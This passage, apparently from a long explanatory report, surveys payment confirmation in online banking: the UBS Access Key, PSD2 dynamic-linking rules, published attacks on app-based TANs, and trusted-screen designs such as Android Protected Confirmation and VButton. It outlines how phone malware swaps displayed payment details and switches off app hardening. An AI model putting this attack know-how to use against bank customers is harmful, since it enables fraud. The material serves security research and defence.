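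ZTIC displays the order that the bank would receive, so its designers, Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues, describe it as a window to the bank's server. It can also identify the customer to the bank, using either a private key stored on the device or a smartcard. The bank relies on the order having arrived through the device's protected connection, and on the device having asked the customer to approve it. The approval doesn't include a separate signature over the displayed text.

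ZTIC is more complicated than a CAP reader because its trusted computing base includes a full TLS implementation and a program that picks payments out of web traffic. If that program fails to recognise a transfer, for example because the bank has redesigned its website, the transfer goes through without confirmation. Blom and colleagues judged that ZTIC could offer stronger guarantees than the other readers they discussed, in exchange for this added complexity, but they did not test it.

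The Swiss bank UBS offered the device as the Access Key. According to CIO's *UBS to deploy IBM secure banking USB device*, the bank intended it mainly for companies adding new payees, and the device displayed the payee's account number for approval. Weigold and Hiltgen (2011), in *Secure confirmation of sensitive transaction data in modern Internet banking services*, combined such confirmation with lists of approved payees, so that customers did not have to confirm every payment. Malware might still raise the amount of a payment to an approved payee, but it could not send the money to an unlisted account.

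### Cost, convenience and current use

Companies received the Access Key free, while private customers paid 65 Swiss francs, according to Finextra's *UBS rolls out IBM ZTIC security hardware to online customers*. FINREAD, an earlier European project for home readers, aimed for tamper-resistant hardware and failed because of the cost. CAP readers were free, but British customers disliked them because they did not want a reader for each bank or to carry one between home and work. Banks reassured customers that they could borrow someone else's reader, which Drimer and colleagues thought unwise because criminals could sell tampered readers on eBay.

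Connected readers need less typing but can require special software or a paid upgrade. The e.dentifier2 worked over USB only with special software, which was available only for Windows and Mac. In Germany, Sparkasse's *Häufig gestellt Fragen und Details zur Einführung von chipTAN-USB* offered owners of some older readers an upgrade to a USB version of chipTAN for 9.90 euros. Apps on the customer's phone cost the bank less and spare the customer a second device. *AppTAN (In)Security*, a research page from the German university FAU, criticises such apps for giving up independent hardware.

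UBS has since withdrawn the Access Key and now directs customers to a phone app, with a bank card and reader as the alternative. The card reader protects payments less well than the Access Key did. In a comparison of Swiss banks' methods, cnlab (2021) notes that customers with the card reader type in whichever digits of the IBAN the browser asks for, so they have no independent second channel. An infected browser can choose those digits, the same weakness RedTeam Pentesting found in chipTAN's instructions twelve years earlier.

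Separate readers remain on sale in 2026. REINER SCT's catalogue, *Chip card reader*, lists models for online banking in Germany, including one that generates chipTAN codes. In Switzerland, UBS's *Secure Digital Banking* still describes a separate card and PIN as necessary for e-banking login, although the bank's page on the Access Key presents the app as the main method. Neither company reports how many customers still use a reader.

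## What does European payment law require, and what was lost when banking moved onto one phone?

Since September 2019, European law has required banks to make customers aware of the amount and payee of an online payment, and to make the approval valid for that payment alone. ChipTAN had only partly achieved this in 2009. The rules come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a 2015 EU law, and a later regulation with the technical details. Over the same period, banks moved both the ordering and the approving of payments onto the customer's phone, which removed the separate screen on which a customer could have noticed a changed order.

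### What the law requires

Article 97 of the directive requires banks to apply "strong customer authentication" when customers open their account online, make an electronic payment or do anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. Customers must provide proof from at least two of three categories: something they know, such as a password; something they possess, such as a bank card; and something inherent to them, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, Article 97(2) also requires dynamic linking, which means the authentication must link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee.

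The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details. *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, a doctoral thesis on mobile banking (Haupert, 2019), reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU regulator that drafted it, received 224 responses to its discussion paper, more than for any earlier EBA project. Under Article 4, authentication must produce a code that the bank accepts only once and that nobody can forge. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block further ones, at least temporarily. The customer need not see the code. It can be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof, according to the regulation's introduction in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018).

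Article 5 contains the rules on dynamic linking:

| Clause | What the bank must ensure | For 500 euros to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) | The payer knows the amount and the payee | The customer learns that 500 euros will go to Anna |
| 5(1)(b) | The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to | The code covers 500 euros to Anna and nothing else |
| 5(1)(c) | The code that the bank accepts matches the original amount and payee | The bank checks the code against the payment, not just whether it is genuine |
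| 5(1)(d) | Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code | If malware raises the amount to 5,000 euros, the code fails |
| 5(2)(a) | The amount and payee stay confidential, authentic and unaltered throughout | Nobody can read or change the order on its way |
| 5(2)(b) | The same protection applies to the information that the payer sees | Malware cannot make the screen show a different payment |

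Clause 5(2)(b) is the closest European law comes to requiring a trusted display. It does not specify hardware, but Haupert concludes that a bank can comply only by using a separate device or a screen that isolated hardware controls during approval. He considers confidentiality less important for payment security, as Gobioff and colleagues did in 1996.

Article 5 does not cover how the payer's "yes" reaches the device. The Dutch card reader let malware on the PC press "OK" for the customer. This would have put the reader at fault under the general rules on authentication, even though its code was correctly bound to the text on its screen.

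### Dynamic linking as a formula

Suppose the customer's device and the bank share a secret key K. Let a be the amount, p the payee's account number and n a number that the bank never repeats, so that nobody can reuse the code. The device calculates the code

c = T(MAC(K, a ‖ p ‖ n))

MAC is a message authentication code, as in the card readers, the sign ‖ means writing one value after another, and T shortens the result to, say, six digits. The bank holds an order with an amount a′ and a payee p′, which may differ from what the device used. It calculates

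c′ = T(MAC(K, a′ ‖ p′ ‖ n))

and pays only if c′ equals c. If someone has changed the 500 euros to 5,000 after the device calculated the code, the two match only by chance, about once in a million for six digits. An attacker who can guess five times before the bank blocks the account has a chance of about one in 200,000.

The fields must have a fixed length or clear separators. Otherwise an amount of 50 with account 01234 and an amount of 500 with account 1234 would both become 5001234, and the same code would be valid for both payments.

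A plain one-time code, such as an authenticator app displays, depends only on the key and the time or a counter, t:

c = T(MAC(K, t))

The code is calculated without using the amount or the payee, so the same six digits could be used to approve 500 euros to Anna or 5,000 euros to a thief. Such a code violates clauses (b) and (d) even if the customer keeps it secret.

A digital signature can replace the MAC and provide the same binding. The device signs a ‖ p ‖ n with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key.

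Some devices with number keys cannot accept the letters that an international account number (IBAN) can contain, so the EBA was asked whether a code may cover only part of the number. Its answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, allows a code to cover a meaningful part of the number or none of it, as long as the bank still meets every requirement of Article 5(1).

A bank can also bind a code to a payment through its own records. It generates a random code, stores it with the order, for example 500 euros to Anna, and rejects it for any other order. Banks that send codes by text message can work this way, with the amount and payee in the same message.

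With either method, malware can change the order before it reaches the bank, and the code is then correctly bound to the thief's payment. The customer can detect this only if the device displays a′ and p′, the values the bank received.

Another weakness of text messages, Haupert points out, is that they travel unencrypted through the phone companies' networks, so anyone who can read one there has a valid code. He concludes that they don't meet the rules. In 2018 the German banks' joint committee argued that they do, because the SIM card is a valid possession element. Haupert agrees about the SIM card, but doesn't think that is enough to make text messages compliant.

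### Batches and exemptions

One approval can cover several payments. Article 5(3)(b) requires the authentication code to be specific to the batch's total and to the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. The EBA answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that the code must depend on every account number, so that changing, adding or deleting any of them invalidates it.

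This is easier than it sounds. A hash function H condenses a list of any length into a short value that in practice changes whenever any character in the list changes. For a total A and payees p₁ to pₖ, the device or the bank can calculate

c = T(MAC(K, A ‖ H(p₁ ‖ p₂ ‖ … ‖ pₖ) ‖ n))

This would have stopped malware from replacing account numbers after the customer had approved a batch. It would not have helped the small firm that paid three employees with chipTAN, because the malware replaced the numbers before the bank received them. The firm needed to see the list of account numbers. In another answer, the EBA says that payers should be able to check the list of payees if they wish. A list on an infected PC would not help them, and a small reader can't comfortably show a thousand account numbers.

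For a batch of payments, the law requires the authentication code to cover the total and the payees, but not how the total is divided among them. If the code covers nothing more, a dishonest employee with malware on the firm's PC could move money from a colleague's salary to their own without invalidating the code. A bank can prevent this by making the code cover each payee's amount too.

Banks may skip strong authentication for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, later payments in a fixed series, and payments that their monitoring rates as low-risk. They may also skip it for remote payments of up to 30 euros, with a limit of either five such payments in a row or 100 euros in total. Haupert calculated that someone with only a customer's password could steal up to 150 euros per account if the bank also waived strong authentication at login and used the five-payment limit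 instead of the 100-euro one. Although that is a small amount per customer, a large phishing campaign could steal a lot this way.

### From two devices to one app

German customers have needed a code called a TAN for each transfer since online banking began there in 1980, according to Haupert, Maier and Müller (2017). The code used to come from outside the device they used to order the payment. By 2015, several German banks, including HypoVereinsbank, DKB and the savings banks, were introducing smartphone apps that supplied the code, according to *An easy target for hackers* (2015), a press release from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). Customers could order the payment on the same phone.

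Haupert distinguishes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How a payment works | What an attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Two devices | The customer orders on a PC and approves in an app on a phone | Both devices |
| Two apps on one phone | The banking app takes the order and a second app approves it | The phone's operating system, or both apps |
| One app | The same app takes the order and approves it | That app, or the operating system |

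Approval apps spread quickly. By April 2018, 17% of the savings banks' roughly 50 million customers were using one, compared with 51% for chipTAN and 31% for text messages. The Sparkasse website now recommends the app, pushTAN, as the safest and most modern method, and describes chipTAN as a secure alternative, for example for people without a smartphone. Kasseler Sparkasse's customer guide *S-pushTAN* (2026) explains that the approval app also works with the savings banks' own banking app.

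Advocates of approval apps argued that the apps preserved the separation in software. REINER SCT's *pushTAN* describes the phone as having two separate logical channels and concludes that this offers the same security as chipTAN. The operating system does isolate apps from each other, but malware that controls the operating system can control both channels. With chipTAN, the malware would also have to control the reader.

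### How separate must the elements be?

Article 9 of the delegated regulation addresses this risk. Banks must ensure that a breach of one authentication element does not compromise the others. If the customer uses any of the elements, or the code itself, on a "multi-purpose device" such as a phone, the bank must limit the damage that would follow from an attacker taking over the device. Article 9(3) lists three measures that every such bank must take:

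- use "separated secure execution environments through the software installed" on the device
- have ways to ensure that neither the payer nor anyone else has altered the software or the device
- have ways to limit the consequences if someone has

The regulation does not define "secure execution environment". The phrase resembles "trusted execution environment" (TEE), but Article 9 refers to separation through installed software and does not mention hardware. Haupert, a researcher, thinks two apps meet the requirement because the operating system isolates one from the other, and that isolated compartments within a single app might also qualify. His reading is not an official ruling, but German savings banks were still offering the two-app combination in April 2026, so supervisors have evidently not treated Article 9 as a ban on it.

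The other two measures are harder to implement because malware that controls the operating system can alter the results of an app's checks. Taken literally, Article 9 would also apply to a password typed into a web browser, where Haupert sees no practical way for a bank to comply. He therefore applies the article only when several elements are on the same device.

Arrangements that comply with Article 9 must also meet the display requirement of Article 5. Haupert judged that neither of the one-phone arrangements did. In April 2019, only a few new Android phones had a hardware-protected confirmation screen, and Apple had not announced one.

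### What Haupert and Müller altered

In 2015 Vincent Haupert and Tilo Müller attacked the savings banks' pushTAN on an Android phone that had both apps installed. Their demonstration, on a research page from FAU, shows what happened to a payment of 10 cents to the tax office:

1. The customer typed the payment into the banking app and sent it. At that moment the malware replaced it with a payment of 13.37 euros to Haupert and kept a copy of the original details.
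2. The bank received the order for 13.37 euros and sent its details and a matching code to the pushTAN app.
3. Before the pushTAN app displayed the details, the malware replaced them with the original ones. The customer saw 10 cents and the expected account number.
4. The customer approved, and the pushTAN app passed the code to the banking app.
5. The bank checked the code against the order for 13.37 euros, found that it matched and paid.

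The customer could discover the theft only in the details of the account statement. Checking the confirmation screen carefully would not have helped, because it showed what the customer expected.

The malware changed only the text on the screen in the third step. Haupert explains that some approval apps sign the details they receive from the bank. If malware changed those details before the app signed them, the signature would not match the order and the bank would reject it. The attack left the cryptographic binding required by clause 5(1)(d) intact but broke the display protection required by clause 5(2)(b).

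Haupert later described a general version of the attack. Most Android apps use the same operating system component to read typed text and display text. Malware that intercepts the component's two functions for reading and setting text can swap the amount and account number in any app that uses it. The attacker only has to find the names each app gives those fields.

Haupert and Müller then studied photoTAN in *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*. In this method, the phone scans a coloured pattern from the bank's website and displays the payment details with a code. A university press release distributed by the German science news service idw quotes a description of photoTAN as fundamentally secure when the customer scans the pattern from a second device. With banking and photoTAN on a single phone, Haupert and Müller changed payments at Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and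 Norisbank. They judged the dedicated photoTAN reader to be about as secure as chipTAN.

The researchers could also copy the photoTAN apps of these three banks and of Comdirect to another phone, which could then approve payments by itself. The apps kept their secrets in unencrypted files and checked that they were on the right phone by reading one or two identification numbers. Malware could also read these numbers from the original phone, and the researchers altered the copied apps to use them. The letter customers used to register a phone also remained valid for any number of phones, so a phisher could ask for a photo of it.

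Copying is the easier of the two problems to solve. Since Android 6 and iOS 9, apps have been able to create keys in protected hardware that does not release them, and to require a fingerprint before each use. But the fingerprint approves whatever the app asks the hardware to sign, and malware may still have altered the payment details the customer sees on the screen.

The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they were. The pushTAN demonstration used a phone with administrator access already enabled. On a customer's phone, malware would first have to exploit a flaw to gain that access unnoticed. Haupert and Müller knew of no actual losses at the time, and thought the small number of users might be one reason. They tested only Android and considered iPhones less likely to catch malware, but saw the same weakness in any method that uses one device for both steps.

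### How the banks replied

Banks replied that they had hardened their apps. Commerzbank did so for photoTAN, and Berliner Volksbank advertised the "high security level" that hardening gave its approval app. Hardening products, which banks buy from specialist companies, check whether anyone has altered an app, look for traces of known attack tools and make the app difficult to analyse. The pushTAN app already contained such a product, which detected the administrator access on the researchers' phone and closed the app. The researchers therefore intercepted the function that reported the result.

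Haupert examined the same product more closely. It protected most of the relevant German banking apps, and he gave it the pseudonym "P Shield" at the manufacturer's request. FAU (2017) reported that the researchers could automatically switch off its protection in 31 apps, including those of the savings banks, Volksbank and Commerzbank. This automation undermined the claim that an attacker would have to start again for every bank.

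photoTAN's supplier largely accepted the criticism. OneSpan's *Mitigating Transaction Manipulation Attacks against App-based Authentication Schemes* recommends hardening because it greatly increases the skill and effort that the attack requires. To prevent the attack completely, the company recommends a separate hardware device. Haupert likewise considers hardening useful as an addition, but not as a substitute for a secure display.

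The security of a bank's confirmation method also affects who bears the loss from a disputed payment. Under a 2016 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a court may presume that the customer approved the payment, or was careless, if the method was "practically insurmountable" at the time. The customer can rebut the presumption with specific evidence that something unusual happened. Haupert argues that a method deserves the presumption only if at least one of the devices involved has a trusted path. A phone on which malware can rewrite the confirmation screen has no trusted path.

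### What phone malware does now

Malware in 2026 often needs less access than Haupert and Müller assumed. The Brazilian trojan that Zimperium documented uses an accessibility service instead of administrator rights, and it hides the real confirmation rather than faking one.

A bank can block simulated taps by asking for a PIN or fingerprint, but this does not prevent every theft. The trojan that Arntz described also steals the phone's PIN, so an app that accepts this PIN as approval is still vulnerable. The modified Indonesian banking apps that ThreatFabric found lack the kind of built-in checks that German banks relied on.

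None of these reports measures how often criminals succeed in Europe. Slides on the website of Landesseniorenrat Bayern (2026), Bavaria's council for older people, give the German banking sector's view. According to the slides, 86% of adults bank online, there are no known losses from attacks on the banks' own systems, and attackers are therefore concentrating on customers. The slides mention phishing, which often requires no malware on the customer's phone.

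### The customer who approves the true details

When a caller posing as the bank's fraud department persuades a customer to approve a correctly displayed transfer, the bank has still met every requirement of Article 5. A dedicated card reader would also have produced a valid code.

PSD2 generally limits the customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised payment to 50 euros if they were only slightly negligent. But a payment the customer approved generally counts as authorised, even if they approved it because of a lie. Banks argue that they can't stop this fraud alone. In a letter to Germany's finance ministry, DSGV (2024), the savings banks' association, stated that most fraud begins outside the banking sector, for example with phishing messages or calls from faked numbers, and asked for the law to cover phone companies and internet platforms as well. The association has an interest in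 sharing the cost, but a bank cannot stop a caller from displaying the bank's number.

heise online's *OLG ruling* describes a 2025 case in which the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered a savings bank to refund part of a phishing victim's loss, even though the victim had been grossly negligent. The main reason was that the login to online banking with pushTAN lacked strong customer authentication. The decision was about the login, not the display of payments.

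Under the European Commission's June 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a consumer in full if someone posing as the bank's staff had manipulated them into a payment. The consumer would have to report the fraud promptly to the police and the bank, and would lose the refund if they had been grossly negligent or taken part in the fraud. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council kept a refund for this kind of impersonation in their provisional agreement of November 2025. The refund would give banks a reason to detect suspicious payments that customers have properly approved, but it would not make the deception visible on the confirmation screen.

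The regulation is not yet in force. The Council adopted its position on it, and on a companion directive, PSD3, by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament's tracker still listed the position as awaited in early November, because it records the text only after the plenary has been told that it has arrived. The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments. Parliament must still hold its second reading before the text can be signed and published in the Official Journal. Until the new rules apply, banks remain bound by PSD2 and the 2018 regulation.

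## Can a phone's secure hardware take over the screen?

Haupert and Müller could rewrite a bank's confirmation screen because Android controlled everything the customer saw. Most phones contain hardware that could take control of the screen from Android while the customer confirms a payment. Their processors use ARM designs that include TrustZone, an extension that provides a TEE. Phone makers routinely use TrustZone to protect keys and fingerprint readers, but few have used it for the screen.

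### How the TEE takes the display from Android

TrustZone divides a phone into a "normal world", which runs Android and its apps, and a "secure world" with its own small operating system. Code in the secure world can reach all of the phone's memory, but code in the normal world can reach only the normal world's memory. Software in the secure world also assigns each device, such as the touchscreen, to one of the two worlds. When the phone starts, it checks and loads the secure world's software before any of Android's, so Android cannot interfere with that process.

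Li, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *VButton*, used this to build a confirmation screen on a Xiaomi phone. Their trusted program works as follows:

1. It assigns the display controller to the secure world, along with the framebuffer, the memory that holds the current picture.
2. It does the same with the touchscreen and the data line that carries touches to the processor. If Android kept that line, malware could insert touches that never happened.
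3. It freezes the picture that Android was showing and draws the confirmation on top.
4. It reads the user's touch directly from the hardware, restores the old picture and returns the devices to Android.

While the secure world controls the screen, Android keeps running but cannot draw on it. Android also still handles the network connection, because network drivers are too complex for the secure world. The payment details therefore pass through untrusted software before reaching the trusted screen, and the bank has to check afterwards that the user saw the right ones.

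Li and colleagues gave their malware full control of Android. The malware's simulated touches did not affect the confirmation, and its fake screen appeared only after the user had answered.

### Recognising the secure screen

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and TEEs, specified a common interface for such screens in its *Trusted User Interface API* (2013). A program in the TEE can use it to show a message with buttons, or to ask for a PIN or password. While the program's screen is visible, Android must not be able to read or change the display, or even detect that a touch has occurred.

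Ordinary software shows a placeholder for a character it can't draw, and may cut off a line that is too long. The specification requires a trusted screen to refuse such text, because a missing character could change an amount. Every phone must have room for at least four lines of 25 characters, and at that minimum width a 34-character IBAN takes two lines. If the backlight goes off, the trusted screen must close, and an interrupted confirmation does not count.

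The specification requires a security indicator to show users that the screen is genuine. The indicator can be something Android cannot control, such as a light or a reserved strip of the screen, or a secret shared with the user, such as a picture that Android cannot read. GlobalPlatform has compared the indicator to the padlock in a web browser.

The comparison also applies to the indicator's weakness, since users must notice when it is missing. Malware can draw a PIN screen without the light and collect the PIN of anyone who doesn't check for the light. The specification recommends that the TEE provide the indicator but lets individual trusted programs do so instead, so users might have to learn a different sign for each program.

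A fake confirmation screen does less harm if the real one collects only a "yes" that the TEE turns into a signature. Malware can draw a copy of the screen and record the user's answer, but it cannot produce the signature.

### Android Protected Confirmation, step by step

Google built such a screen into Android 9. Danisevskis (2018), in *Android Protected Confirmation*, presented it as the first interface in a major mobile operating system that let apps use a hardware-protected screen for critical transactions. An app doesn't need any code of its own in the TEE. Anna's payment would work like this:

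1. The bank's app creates a pair of keys and specifies that the private key may sign only messages the user has confirmed. The private key stays in the phone's secure hardware.
2. The app sends the public key to the bank with an attestation certificate, which records this restriction.
3. The customer enters the payment. The app sends it to the bank, which returns "extra data" containing a nonce, a number that it will never use again.
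4. The app gives Android the prompt text, such as "Pay 500 euros to Anna?", and the extra data.
5. The TEE takes over the screen and displays the text. On the Pixel 3, Google's first phone with the feature, 9to5Google described a stark white screen. The user pressed the power button twice to confirm or the volume-up button to cancel.
6. A program in the TEE called ConfirmationUI combines the text and the extra data into one message. It then issues a confirmation token, which Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes as a cryptographic statement that the user has confirmed that message.
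7. The app asks KeyMint, the key manager in the TEE, to sign the message. KeyMint relies on the token as evidence of the user's approval.
8. The app sends the message and the signature to the bank.

If t is the prompt text, e the extra data and sk the private key, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, (t, e))

Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* lists the checks that the bank must then make:

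- The signature is valid, and so is the chain of certificates for the key.
- The certificate shows that the key requires trusted confirmation. If it is an RSA key, it must not also permit encryption or decryption. RSA decryption uses the same calculation as signing, so malware might otherwise obtain a signature by requesting a decryption.
- The extra data belongs to a new request that the bank has not yet processed.
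- The prompt text describes the action that the bank is about to carry out.

A bank that skips the last check loses most of the protection. Suppose malware changes the order to 5,000 euros for a thief, and the bank returns a nonce for that order. The malware passes this nonce to the TEE with the text "Pay 500 euros to Anna?", and the customer approves. The signature and the nonce are correct, so the bank can detect the theft only by checking the text. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the bank generate the sentence with the same code as the app and compare the two strings, so that it doesn't have to interpret sentences in many languages.

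The bank also has to know whose phone it enrolled. Malware already present at enrolment could register a key from a thief's phone, and that key would have a genuine certificate. Li and colleagues describe a similar "relay" attack on their system, in which a fake app obtains approvals from a different phone. They recommend that users explicitly enrol their device on first use.

Protected Confirmation protects the integrity of the message but doesn't keep it secret, because the text passes from the app through Android, where malware can read it. Google advises developers not to display anything in the prompt that they wouldn't otherwise show on the phone, and to encrypt the signed message on its way to the bank. European law requires payment details to stay confidential, so the bank must protect them by other means.

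The button press does not show who pressed it, so a bank can require a fingerprint as well. Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Android Protected Confirmation* calls this combination a model solution for the European rules on dynamic linking, and compares the feature to a class 4 card reader. The university was running a project to promote the technology.

### The rules for phone makers

Phone makers can offer the feature only if they meet the conditions listed in the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*. They must assume that an attacker has taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system.

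| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| No component that the kernel controls can drive the wire of the confirmation button | The kernel could send the electrical signal of a press |
| The prompt ignores input for at least the first second | A prompt could appear just as the user presses the button for another reason |
| The screen does not rotate | A compromised system could place buttons misleadingly or manipulate the text |
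| The prompt shows the full text or cancels the transaction | Malware could push the real amount off the screen |
| No notifications appear over the prompt | A notification could cover the details or give a false explanation for them |
| Streaming and screen-sharing software can neither show the prompt nor answer it | A remote operator could approve the payment |

The rule about the wire excludes some obvious designs. For example, a phone's power button may be connected to its power-management chip, which the kernel may be able to control. On-screen buttons are an alternative, but the TEE must then control the touchscreen and clear any earlier input. All the components involved also need trusted firmware, especially the one that drives the display panel, which could hide the prompt from the user.

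The message can be at most 6,144 bytes long, including the extra data and a header that the user doesn't see. The rules give no reason for this number, but a fixed maximum lets the trusted code reserve enough memory in advance. In practice, the text must be shorter than that, because all of it has to fit on the screen at once. The screen has enough room for one payment, but not for a batch with hundreds of account numbers.

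Android may refuse to show the prompt while accessibility services are running. This could disrupt a trojan like the one in Brazil, which depends on such a service, but it could also exclude people who need a screen reader. The bank then has to offer another method. If that method is an ordinary app screen, malware can switch on an accessibility service to make the bank fall back to that screen. Li and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre a downgrade attack, and suggest rejecting or investigating unprotected requests from a phone that has used the protected method before.

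### Why so few phones have it

At launch, Google named several partners that planned to use the feature. Royal Bank of Canada wanted it for transfers between individuals. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, had demonstrated in a test environment how patients could confirm a dose on their phone instead of a separate remote control. Only the Pixel 3 and 3 XL supported it, and Google said it was working with other manufacturers.

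Google's *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (2023) announced a pilot with the Swiss bank UBS that would let customers with a Pixel 6 or 7 confirm payments on the trusted screen. Google still hoped to form an industry alliance. According to *More Security for Mobil Transactions* (June 2023), an announcement from UBS's project partner, Bern University of Applied Sciences, only Pixel phones from the Pixel 3 onwards supported Protected Confirmation.

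Google's developers later tried to retire the feature. According to *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a message copied in OmniROM, an independent version of Android, phone makers needed a substantial amount of device-specific interface code in the TEE. This code was expensive to maintain, and they could not share one implementation. App developers had not adopted the feature because Android offered other ways to confirm a user's intent, such as keys that work only after a fingerprint or PIN. The message describes these keys as less secure than a trusted screen but more widespread.

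OmniROM's *Merge "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation" into main* records a related change to an internal interface and also cites the lack of supporting devices. The two causes probably reinforced each other. A bank has to build another method anyway if most of its customers' phones lack the trusted screen, and phone makers have little reason to pay for a screen that few apps use.

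A later change restored the interface to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", according to OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*. That wording doesn't make clear whether Google wanted to keep the feature or retire it more consistently.

Google's reference page, last updated in February 2026, has no deprecation notice for the interface, and Google's developer guide presents the feature as available on supported phones. Neither lists those phones, and an app has to check each device for support. The Bern statement from June 2023 is the latest dated account of which models support the feature, so a bank cannot assume that its Android customers have a trusted screen.

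### Apple's wired button

Apple's secure hardware protects a button press but not what the screen shows. A physical line connects a button to the Secure Enclave, a separate part of Apple's chips that stores keys and handles fingerprint and face recognition. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* explains that even software with full control of the operating system cannot imitate a press. Apple calls this "secure intent" and uses it for Apple Pay and the last step in pairing a fingerprint keyboard with a Mac.

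On an iPhone with Face ID, the user confirms a payment by pressing the side button twice. The press is needed because a user can look at a phone without deciding to pay. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) notes that Apple could have put the confirmation button on the screen, but that anything there is only as secure as the operating system. On devices with Touch ID, the fingerprint scan is the confirmation.

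The press, like a touch on a security key, does not prove what the screen showed, so malware that took over iOS could display a false price. This is much harder than drawing over another app, because the malware would first have to get past iOS's defences.

| | Android key that needs a fingerprint | Android Protected Confirmation | Apple's secure intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What draws the prompt | The app or Android | The TEE | The operating system |
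| What the approval proves | That the user touched the fingerprint sensor | That someone approved this text | That someone pressed the button |
| Where it works | Widespread on Android | Pixel 3 and later, as of June 2023 | All iPhones since the iPhone X, and many other Apple devices |

Apple's method is much more widely available, partly because it requires less of the secure hardware. It uses a wire, which needs no trusted code to draw text. Apple also makes both the phone and its operating system, whereas Google would have had to persuade many manufacturers to write and maintain such code.

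### Designs with less trusted code

VButton protects the confirmation screen without putting a complete interface into the TEE. The bank's server draws the confirmation as an image and signs it. The trusted program displays the image, waits for a touch and signs a report. The report contains a hash of the image, a nonce and the time between the image's appearance and the user's answer, so a bank could reject an approval that came too quickly for anyone to have read the details. The trusted program has about 500 lines of code, and its drivers have another 800. A confirmation took 376 milliseconds to appear, compared with 208 for an ordinary screen in the same app.

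VButton also has a mode without a separate confirmation screen, for simple actions such as following someone on Twitter. Android draws the button, while the TEE reads the touches and takes screenshots of the button at random intervals. If malware covers the button, the screenshots do not match the server's image, and the server rejects the request.

One weakness of the comparison is that Li and colleagues used a perceptual hash of only 64 bits. Perceptual hashes give similar images similar values so that scaling does not matter, and two buttons that differ by one letter in a name might therefore produce the same value. The researchers tested a fake screen but not a near-identical button.

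*TruZ-View* (Ying, Thavai and Du, 2019) lets Android draw the entire screen except for the sensitive parts. When the user has to confirm a payment, the secure world copies the screen image, erases the areas for the message and the buttons, and writes the text there itself. It blurs everything else so that malware cannot add its own instructions. If malware swaps the "Yes" and "Cancel" buttons, the labels move with them, because the secure world writes each label on the button that has that function.

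The trusted part of TruZ-View has about 3,500 lines of code, plus screen drivers and a cryptographic library. Ying and colleagues compare this with 100,000 lines for a standard interface library and 500,000 for a toolkit, but both come from desktop systems. VButton is a fairer comparison, at about 1,300 lines including its drivers. TruZ-View is easier for app developers to use. In the 14 open-source apps that the researchers modified, each use needed at most six extra lines of code. TruZ-View does not support scrolling or animation on the protected screen.

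Their prototype also illustrates the difficulty that Google's developers complained about. Chip makers usually keep the documentation for their display hardware confidential, so Ying and colleagues could not write a screen driver for the TEE. Instead, they used a Raspberry Pi, a small separate computer, to draw the secure picture and a hardware switch to choose which picture reached the screen. An LED lit up when the secure world was in control.

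### Flaws in the trusted part

Danisevskis wrote that neither malware in an app nor a compromised operating system could trick the user into authorising anything. Racouchot's 2023 talk, *A UC analysis of Android Protected Confirmation*, illustrated the threat with a $100 transfer to Bob that a compromised system changes to $500 for Eve. But *Attacking and Fixing the Android Protected Confirmation Protocol* (2025) described two attacks that could let someone with full control of Android issue transactions without the user's consent, and demonstrated an attack on a Pixel phone.

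Both flaws were in the protocol's design, so a phone maker could have followed Google's rules exactly and still been vulnerable. The paper proposes small corrections and proves that the corrected protocol provides the intended guarantee, assuming the TEE itself works properly.

TEEs have also had serious flaws. In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University showed that an attacker who controlled Android could extract protected keys from several generations of Samsung's Galaxy phones, because of mistakes in the key-management software in TrustZone. Those phones did not have Google's trusted screen, but a similar flaw could expose a confirmation key. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with the private key from their TEE could produce any approval without showing the user anything.

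A separate chip can make the key harder to steal. The UBS pilot planned to use StrongBox, which Google describes as a certified hardware vault with protection against physical attacks. But the code that draws the prompt and reports the user's answer still runs in the TEE. An attacker who takes over that code may not need to steal the key, because they can report an approval the user never gave.

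## Can a PC connect an enclave safely to its screen and keyboard?

A phone's TEE can take over the touchscreen because ARM chips signal internally whether trusted code or Android is using a device. Ordinary PCs with Intel or AMD processors lack this signal. Their closest equivalent to a TEE is the enclave, a region of a program's memory that the processor protects from all other software, including the operating system. Intel introduced enclaves to PCs in 2015 as SGX.

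A bank could put its payment code and signing key into an enclave, where malware could neither read nor change them. But the enclave relies on the operating system to read the keyboard and draw on the screen. So malware that controls the operating system can still get a thief's payment signed, as it can with a secure element that has no screen.

Weiser and Werner (2017) point out in *SGXIO* that Intel designed SGX for cloud computing and copy protection, where the person with physical access to the machine is a possible attacker. A trusted path exists to serve that person, so its designers must assume they are not an attacker. Intel had a protected video path, PAVP, but it worked only for specific devices and uses, and its code was secret.

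### A small layer beneath the operating system

One way to close the gap is to put a hypervisor under the operating system, a layer of software that controls which memory and devices the operating system can reach. In 2012, Zhou, Gligor, Newsome and McCune used one to reserve a device for a trusted program, so that Windows or Linux could not access the device while it was reserved.

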